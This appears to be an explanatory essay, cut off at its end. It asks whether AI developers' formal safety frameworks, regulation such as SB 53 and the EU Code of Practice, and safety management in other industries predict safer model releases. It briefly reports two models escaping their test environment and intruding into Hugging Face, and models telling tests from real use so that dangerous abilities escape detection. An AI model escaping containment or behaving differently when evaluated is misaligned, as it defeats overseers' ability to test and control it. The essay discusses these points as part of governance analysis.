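# Does formal safety process at AI developers predict safer model releases?

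## What formal safety process is, and what it would have to predict

An AI developer's formal safety process is the written policies, named decision-makers, committees, and required tests and reports that govern how it develops and releases models. This process matters most at developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Its central part is the safety framework, a published policy on how the developer identifies, measures and limits severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The part outsiders see most often is the system card, a report published with a new model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

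Safety frameworks date only from 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, proposed the idea, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union has rules with a similar aim. These frameworks and rules don't settle whether releases are safer as a result, because a company can produce many policies and reports and still release a dangerous model, and another might take great care but write little down.

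### One model, from training to release

Before a developer finishes training its most capable model yet, its safety framework may already set a few capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards or a pause once a model reaches them. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR quoted in late 2025, set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI set two thresholds, "High", which required adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical", which required them during development, even if the company did not plan to release the model.

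During training, the developer runs quick automated tests at set points. After training, it runs slower dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm. Testers ask the model expert questions, set it hacking tasks, and compare how novices perform with and without it. They also have to draw out the model's full ability (called elicitation), because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. Suppose the imagined model does so well in biology that the testers can't rule out that it has crossed the threshold. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reached that position in 2025, and that all three added stronger protections as a precaution.

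The developer adds safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and perhaps limiting access to vetted customers. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since a thief who copies them gets the model without the filters. Typically a safety committee then reviews the results, and a named executive or the board chooses whether to release, release with restrictions, wait or stop. Staff may already have been using the model for weeks by then (internal deployment), so part of the risk starts before the release decision. The developer publishes the system card on release day, then monitors how people use the model and can restrict or withdraw it.

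METR sorts the contents of the twelve published frameworks into nine parts.

| Part of the framework | What it settles | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How the developer stops others from copying the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | What limits the developer puts on access and use | 12 |
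| Conditions for halting deployment | When a release has to wait | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When training has to stop | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How hard testers must try to bring out dangerous abilities | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When, and how often, testing happens | 9 |
| Accountability | Who checks that the company follows the policy | 12 |
| Updating | How the company may change the policy | 12 |

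The counts show only whether a framework includes a part, not how strict that part is. Even so, the pattern is a little worrying, because every framework provides for oversight and for its own revision but only seven address elicitation, and nearly every later step depends on accurate test results.

### From promises to legal duties

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023) lists security testing, protection of model weights, watermarks for AI-generated audio and images, and reports on what each system can and cannot do. The companies promised to test their systems but did not specify any test result that would make them hold back a release. Anthropic's first framework, in September, and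 OpenAI's, in December, specified such results as thresholds.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set out which risks it considered intolerable. In the most extreme case, according to the UK government, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty, compared with the twelve published frameworks METR counted.

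The EU's AI Act turned part of this into law. Its Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is formally voluntary. Following it gives developers an accepted way to show that they meet the Act's duties, and those that don't follow it must show this by other means. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

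That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to define measurable tiers for the main severe risks, allow a margin for error in their tests and safeguards, and proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Before release, they must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report with a detailed justification of that judgement, the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, and an account of how the company made the decision. They must also give the AI Office their unredacted framework and, at least once a year, review their own lapses from it.

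These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The evaluation unit has only 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

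California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is a milder successor to a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year (State of California, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). These larger developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any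 assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

A developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, which was not true of any earlier commitment. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, while the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion.

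Both regimes let the developer decide how much risk is too much and write its own standard, which the authorities then hold it to. A company with vague thresholds therefore has less to breach. Under SB 53, a company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this design. It argues that companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design the practices and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks. The design is reasonable if government bodies do check those claims, but otherwise the law mostly guarantees that companies produce documents.

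### Three links between a document and a safe release

Formal process can predict safer releases only if the company does what it wrote, doing so lowers the risk, and outsiders can see the difference. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Written safety rules don't shape a company's conduct when its daily practice is disconnected from them, which organisational researchers call decoupling. For example, a company could comply with a framework that requires evaluations before release, yet run them only after fixing the launch date, with no time left to act on a bad result.

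Whether a developer's conduct lowers the risk of a release depends on whether the prescribed steps work. A developer can follow its framework to the letter and still misjudge the model. Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers with ten attempts could still get past a model's defences against malicious instructions about half the time. They also found that many frameworks don't connect a measured capability to any estimate of real-world harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often tell a test from real use. This makes testing less dependable, because a dangerous ability can escape notice before release.

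What outsiders see of a model's safety may also differ from what is true, because most of what they know comes from the company that sells the model. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, that the EU learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. SB 53 might not have helped much, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. An intrusion that hurts nobody probably falls outside that definition unless the model also deceived its developer.

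It helps to test the links separately, because a comparison between companies could easily find nothing even if the process does some good, and a null result would not show which link was weak. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the three links is a fairly strong correlation of 0.7, and they form a simple chain with nothing else connecting the two ends. The correlation between the quality of a company's documents and the safety that outsiders observe is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. With twelve developers, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Even links of 0.8 each would give only 0.51.

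### What "safer" could mean

"Safer release" is ambiguous too. At least four things under that name are measurable, at least roughly:

- Behaviour in tests: how often the model does something harmful when testers ask it to or give it the opportunity.
- Strength of safeguards relative to capability. A weak model needs little protection, so the useful measure is whether the protections keep up with what the model could do in the wrong hands.
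- Harm after release, meaning the damage that people do with the model, or that the model does by itself, once customers have it.
- Risk during internal deployment: what could go wrong while only the developer's own staff are running the model.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how far these measures can differ. It was a clear failure of control while the models were in the developer's own hands, so it counts heavily as internal risk. A tally of harm after release would omit it, because no customer's use of a released product caused it. It was also unrelated to safeguards such as filters against weapons questions, which take up much of the space in system cards, so OpenAI could have had excellent filters that same week. Evidence that formal process goes with safety on one of these measures should therefore only modestly raise our confidence that it does on the others.

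### Predicting and causing

If developers with more process release safer models, there could be two different explanations. A treatment effect is a change in safety that the process itself causes, for example when a required test finds a problem that people would otherwise have missed, or when a committee delays a launch. A selection effect is a link that exists because organisations that were already safer adopt the process. For example, cautious founders hire safety researchers early, build better safeguards and also write a long framework. Their models might be just as safe without the framework.

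An insurer or business customer choosing between developers needs only a prediction, so formal process is useful to them even if it predicts safer releases only through selection, meaning that more cautious companies adopt it. A legislature that wants to impose process on everyone needs to know the treatment effect, or how much the process itself improves safety, because a law can make a careless company write a framework but can't make its founders cautious. A mandate also makes having a framework less informative. When frameworks were voluntary, outsiders could infer something about a company from its having one. Now that SB 53 requires every large developer it covers to have one, they can infer very little from that alone, and whatever predictive value remains has to come from what the framework contains and how the company uses it.

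Selection can also make safety process look less effective than it is. The developers that added extra protections in 2025 did so because their models had become more dangerous, much as the sickest patients in a hospital tend to get the most treatment. A simple comparison could therefore link more process to riskier releases even if the process lowers the risk of each release, so a fair comparison has to account for the models' capabilities.

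The clearest evidence would come from developers that adopted a safety process for reasons unrelated to their own caution. SB 53 comes fairly close to providing this, because it imposed duties on companies whether or not they wanted them. But it applied to all the large developers from the same day, so there is no comparable group outside the law. Their models also changed a great deal that year, which makes it hard to isolate the law's effect by comparing releases before and after it.

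## Theory, and the record of safety management in other industries

Older industries provide the good comparison groups that AI developers lack. Over the past forty years, thousands of factories, chemical plants and hospitals have adopted written safety procedures, some by choice and some because a government required it. Researchers have compared injuries, leaks and deaths at these sites with those at similar sites, or at the same sites earlier. How far the results apply to AI depends on why formal process helps when it does, so this section starts with the theory.

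### How process could lower risk

In most organisations, somebody knows about a hazard well before the people with the power to fix it do. A required test or report makes a company look for problems that nobody has much personal incentive to find, and it gives the results to a manager, who can't later claim not to have known. If process works mainly by uncovering information, harm should fall most for the hazards it covers, and at least some of the reports should contain bad news.

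Process can also give someone a veto. The people building a product usually want to ship it, but if they need a safety officer's signature, the default is that it doesn't ship. A working veto should leave traces, such as delays, added conditions and cancelled projects. A veto that nobody uses for ten years should raise some suspicion, though it may still be working if staff fix problems early because they expect a refusal.

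Written rules can commit a company to caution before it faces pressure to take risks. Executives who write a policy in a calm year may sincerely want a cautious rule that they would drop in a race with a competitor. Such a rule holds only if breaking it has consequences, such as a fine, a lawsuit or embarrassment. On this account, companies with and without a formal safety process should behave much alike in easy times and differ under pressure, and the difference should shrink where a company can rewrite its rules without consequences.

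Process also helps an organisation remember. Staff take what they learned with them when they leave, but the lesson of an accident can stay in a log or in a rule added afterwards. The benefit should build up over years as the organisation repeats fewer old mistakes. Learning this way also requires a steady supply of small mistakes, which is awkward for AI.

### How it could fail to

The best-known reason for doubt comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them of a proper organisation, whether or not the structures help with the work. Where a structure gets in the way of the work, organisations decouple the two, even if nobody lies, and managers avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap.

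If decoupling is common, we would expect companies to adopt safety codes mostly in response to public distrust, and harm to change little afterwards. Nash found that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control. That fits the prediction about adoption, though the public may distrust an industry because it really is dangerous.

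Lauren Edelman added the role of law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil rights law forbade discrimination at work but left unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Such symbolic compliance should be most common where a law is vague, stresses procedure and is weakly enforced. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice have at least the first two features, since they let each developer write its own standard.

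Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't check directly whether a hospital is good or a plant is safe, so they check the system of control instead, such as whether a procedure exists or whether someone signed the form. Organisations then arrange their work so that it is easy to audit. On Power's account, adding an outside auditor should improve the records more than the accident rate.

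*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes "safety work", which is what people do in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, meetings and audits, from the "safety of work", which is how likely the actual job is to hurt someone. Much safety work serves to reassure managers or satisfy regulators, and it may or may not make the job less dangerous. The amount of safety work should therefore be a poor guide to risk. It could even raise risk by making people confident about a hazard that nobody has really examined.

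These theories are compatible, since one company could easily have a useful incident log and a committee that does nothing to improve safety. Their predictions differ most clearly about what happens just after an organisation adopts a process. If the process works, harm should fall relative to harm at similar organisations that did not adopt it.

### Certified workplaces and their injuries

The most encouraging evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace health and safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. The standard requires certified workplaces to have certain procedures in place, but not to achieve a particular injury rate. In this respect it closely resembles an AI developer's safety framework.

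*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The certified group included only about 300 workplaces, according to *Prioritizing people*, a summary by BSI, which sells such certificates. The researchers matched certified workplaces to others that seemed about equally likely to seek certification, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, so that a constant difference between the groups would not be counted as an effect of certification.

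The study found both a selection effect and a treatment effect. Workplaces that went on to certify already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After certification, cases fell by a further 20% relative to the matched group, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%. If, for example, a typical workplace has 10 cases a year and a future adopter has 8, the adopter would have about 6.4 after certification. A customer who relies on the certificate would be right to expect 3.6 fewer cases than at a typical workplace, but the process caused only 1.6 of that difference. A government that required every company to certify could hope for a 20% reduction at most, and probably less, because unwilling companies would put less effort into it.

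Matching can only account for differences that appear in the records. If a new plant manager who cares about safety both seeks the certificate and repairs the machines, the certificate's estimated effect will include the effect of the repairs. Still, this is about the best evidence available that a certificate for procedures predicts outcomes.

ISO 9001 is a useful comparison because it is a standard for quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to make its products consistently, and not for safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted the standard, while total injury costs did not fall. Adopters also grew faster and were much less likely to go out of business, so they may have been better run in ways the matching missed,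 which could explain part of the slight fall in injuries. The contrast with OHSAS 18001 suggests that general administrative discipline does little for safety and that a process has to concern the hazard itself, though only tentatively, because the two studies used different samples and methods.

The benefit may also depend on the kind of operation. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers with the certificate. The manufacturers' safety performance improved after certification, and more so where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part spreads quickly to others.

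### A voluntary code without penalties

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own programme, more closely resembles the voluntary AI frameworks. The industry's trade association created it in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for practices such as a waste-reduction programme, but each company decided how much waste to cut. Companies graded their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results.

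King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Firms that emitted more than expected were more likely to be members. This selection effect was the opposite of the one for OHSAS 18001.

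One reasonable explanation for this difference is that a certificate requiring an outside audit is easier to get for companies that already manage safety well, so it tends to attract them. A programme with no outside check is almost as easy for a dirty company to join as for a clean one, and the dirty company has more to gain from looking respectable. King and Lenox describe such a programme as a possible "smoke screen", because it makes companies look alike and so protects the worst of them from attention. This explanation is incomplete, since large and well-known firms also joined disproportionately, and they had reputations to protect whatever their emissions were.

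After the programme began, members' relative emissions improved more slowly than those of non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation of the usual yearly change. In absolute terms, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by less than 2. The difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make their emissions look higher. The results suggest that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, but the evidence that it slowed them down is weaker.

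Later work on pollution found worse results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for the fact that firms chose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while the average plant cut its pollution by 4% a year.

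The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached nearly the opposite result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, they counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of them, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants. But firms with more dangerous plants might be more likely to join, so the researchers looked for a factor that affected joining but not accidents. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that federal law would force it to cut anyway. A firm with a high share loses little by also promising the industry to cut pollution, and the equipment that captures those pollutants doesn't prevent explosions. With this correction, membership lowered accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%.

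The 69% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many accidents the programme prevented, though the programme may well have prevented some. The figure is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it implies that without the programme members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. For accidents that involved process failures or breaches related to the codes, the same method gives 6.70 per 100 without the programme, which can't be right because these are a subset of all accidents. Matching plants by their recorded characteristics instead gives a reduction of only 0.66 per 100.

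Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the split between accidents and pollution by who benefits from reducing each. An explosion exposes the company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent some explosions fairly cheaply by paying attention. Cutting pollution often takes new equipment, and the company gains little from it where the law doesn't limit the pollutant. If this is right, a voluntary process mostly helps companies do what was already in their interest.

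Even the benefit for accidents may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that early adopters gained the most, or that the rest of the industry caught up. They also recount direct evidence of decoupling from a check by the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation. The programme requires members to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 the group telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about them. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine, or about one facility in ten overall. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, after the association had introduced reviews by industry peers, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able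 to give the required information.

The association responded to its critics by requiring outside certification from 2005, with renewal every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents, though serious accidents are rare enough that it could have missed a modest benefit. These results suggest that the lack of checking was not the whole problem. They look much as Power would have predicted, since the certifiers examined management systems and the codes still set no level of emissions.

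### Planning by law, and inspection by lottery

When governments require a safety process, companies mostly lose the choice of whether to adopt it. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The laws did not prescribe a technology or set a maximum level of chemical releases. SB 53 has much the same structure.

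*Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those under these laws with those in other states. Plants under the laws cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. For scale, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* puts the effect of state pollution prevention programmes, a related group of policies, at 11% to 15% of annual releases.

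This is the most relevant positive result for legislators, because the plants didn't volunteer. But states chose whether to pass such a law, and those that did may also have been tightening other rules or facing more public pressure. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Bennear did examine whether plants simply reported fewer chemicals, which can create an improvement that exists only on paper. Pounds of chemicals are also only a rough measure of harm.

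Random selection addresses self-selection better than any matching method can. California's workplace safety regulator picks some employers for inspection at random within high-injury industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected employers with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected employers relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

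The design wasn't quite a true experiment, because the researchers did not have the list the regulator had drawn its sample from and had to build the comparison group themselves, and because inspectors had some discretion over which selected firms to visit. A US Department of Labor review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the causal evidence as moderate.

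The same three researchers later studied a real lottery, in a federal programme that inspects workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. It covered 13,251 workplaces, according to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work. Over the year of the inspection and the following three years, workplaces selected by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Among those that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4%. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it may be an underestimate, because inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that were not selected. The reduction in risk is small, but if the estimate is right, the inspections are a good use of public money. Each one cost the government about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

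The lottery results suggest that inspections by an outsider who can impose penalties make workplaces slightly safer, but such inspections differ from a company's own safety process. The estimated effect is 20% for certification with matching, 9.4% for inspections with partly random selection, and 3% to 4% for inspections with a full lottery. These are different interventions in different workplaces, so the comparison is loose. But estimated effects often shrink as study design improves, so it is sensible to treat the 20% as optimistic.

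### One checklist, two results

Surgeons have tested a much shorter safety process, the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Alex Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after, at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

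Many health systems then made the checklist compulsory. Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range includes a worthwhile benefit but not the near-halving in the first study.

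The checklist was much the same in both studies, so something else must explain the different results. In the eight hospitals, local teams had volunteered, trained their colleagues and knew that researchers were recording the results. Ontario's hospitals had to report a compliance rate, and nearly all of them reported one close to 100%. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, suggested in an editorial on the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed there because staff did not really use it. If so, this is another case of decoupling, and the compliance figures were useless for identifying which hospitals really used the checklist.

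The first study may also have overstated the checklist's effect. It had no control group, so its estimate includes the effect of anything else that improved at those hospitals during the year. The share of patients who received all six basic safety measures rose only from 34% to 57%, which seems a modest change to have halved the death rate. The eight hospitals also began with twice Ontario's death rate, which left them more room to improve. The checklist probably does help when a team takes it seriously, but by less than the original figures suggest.

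### A safety case for an unsafe aircraft

Counting outcomes works for injuries and surgical deaths because there are many of them. For disasters that happen once in a generation, the best available evidence is often a close investigation of a single failure.

On 2 September 2006 a British surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaping fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct. The dangerous arrangement of ducts and fuel tanks dated from design changes decades earlier.

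The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence and reasoning for claiming that a system is acceptably safe. The contractor BAE Systems had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The ministry's project team managed the work, and a separate company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. On paper, the arrangement had nearly everything that an AI safety framework would require, including a systematic list of hazards, a responsible official and an outside reviewer.

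Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had handed over the work with about 40% of the hazards still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified", without making this clear to its customer. The project team approved it without adequate scrutiny, and QinetiQ signed off on work that it hadn't properly checked. Those involved all assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as documenting what they already believed. Haddon-Cave judged that competent work would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash.

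Rae and Provan's distinction fits this case almost exactly, since four years of safety work left the aircraft as dangerous as before. Each of the three organisations could also take comfort from the other two being involved, so the extra layers of review may have made things worse. Crash inquiries give a biased picture, because nobody investigates the crashes that safety cases prevented by catching a fault. The Nimrod case shows that a hazard can go unexamined despite a complete set of documents and reviewers, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

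### When process went with safety, and how AI differs

In these records, formal process was associated with better safety mainly where it addressed a specific hazard and the company itself stood to lose from an accident. It also mattered whether the people closest to the danger used the process, since a hospital or an aircraft programme could meet every reporting requirement even if they did not. None of the studies varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement.

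The role of penalties is harder to establish. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Its inspectors visited plants, and a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could close a plant. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The chemical association had never expelled a member for failing to meet its code, and one of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The nuclear case is a single history without a comparison group, but together with the inspection lottery and the failure of certification in chemicals, it suggests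 that an outside check needs to be backed by a credible penalty.

AI resembles nuclear power in having few firms. With a dozen or so frontier developers, a regulator could examine each one closely. Even the EU's small evaluation unit would have three people for each company with a published framework, though how outsiders could audit AI developers is a separate question. But nuclear operators hardly competed with one another, while AI developers race to release first, so the developers' rules have to hold under much more pressure.

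The small number of firms and the rarity of severe harm also make a study like the ones above close to impossible. Suppose six developers have weak process and each has a 5% chance of a severe incident in any year, while six others have strong process, which halves that chance. The twelve together would have about 0.45 incidents a year. By a standard calculation, researchers would need around 68 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about 150 years. For the most severe risks, the evidence about AI therefore has to come from near misses, tests and the company's visible decisions, and a developer has few such errors of its own to learn from unless it records near misses carefully.

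Whether voluntary process helps also depends on who would bear the harm. A developer loses a great deal if someone steals its model weights, so even voluntary process probably helps with security, as it may have with chemical accidents. If someone uses a model to help make a weapon, most of the damage falls on other people, and the developer's incentives look more like those for pollution. A catastrophe would also hurt the developer through lawsuits and regulation, but perhaps not enough to outweigh the rewards of releasing early.

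Managers of chemical plants mostly know what to do once they pay attention to safety: fit guards on machines, watch for a build-up of pressure, and keep flammable liquids away from sparks. AI developers are still working out which safeguards are effective, so their process may reveal a danger they have no reliable remedy for except to wait. But Lo and colleagues found the largest gains in complex and tightly coupled operations, which surely include training and running a frontier model. Good process could therefore help more in AI than in an ordinary factory, if developers can find out what it should contain.

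Frontier models also change much faster than factories do. The chemical industry's certificates lasted three years, and the federal inspection study measured injuries over four years. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time, each with abilities that earlier tests did not cover. Preparing the Nimrod's safety case took about four years, and it still missed the fire risk, even though the aircraft had been flying for decades. A developer that releases a new model every few months has to do the equivalent work in weeks.

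## What the frameworks commit developers to

The Nimrod aircraft had a complete set of safety documents, so knowing which parts each AI framework contains isn't enough. The framework also has to narrow the company's choices. If it allows the company either to release a dangerous model or to hold it back, nobody can use it to predict the decision, or to show afterwards that the company broke its word.

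### Scoring the texts

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure this. The paper, from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, grades twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, setting an acceptable level of risk, reducing risk, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

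The researchers gave each framework a score on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, for a total of 780 scores. Frameworks earned less for saying the company "may consider" a step than for saying it "will" take it. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for governance. Two others then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

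| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Acceptable risk | Reducing risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

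Overall scores ran from 8%, for Cohere, to 34%. The low level isn't very informative by itself, because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. The 54% is more interesting. It is what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion, so each promise behind it already appears in somebody's framework. (The study's abstract gives 51%, apparently because it uses a lower figure for acceptable risk than the results section does.)

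Even so, 54% is probably a little too high for what frontier developers could promise. Taking the highest of twelve scores each time favours scores that were too generous by mistake. Also, 16 of the 65 best scores went to companies outside the five in the table, some of which give up little by promising an audit or a pause because their models are less capable. SaferAI helped to write the framework of one such company, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%.

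Small gaps between companies' overall scores mean little. Raising the score on one criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to the overall score, so Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is equivalent to roughly three such judgements.

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices. The study's scores are therefore best read as describing late 2025. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and Meta's earlier framework, which both companies have since replaced.

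### Acceptable risk, and who can say no

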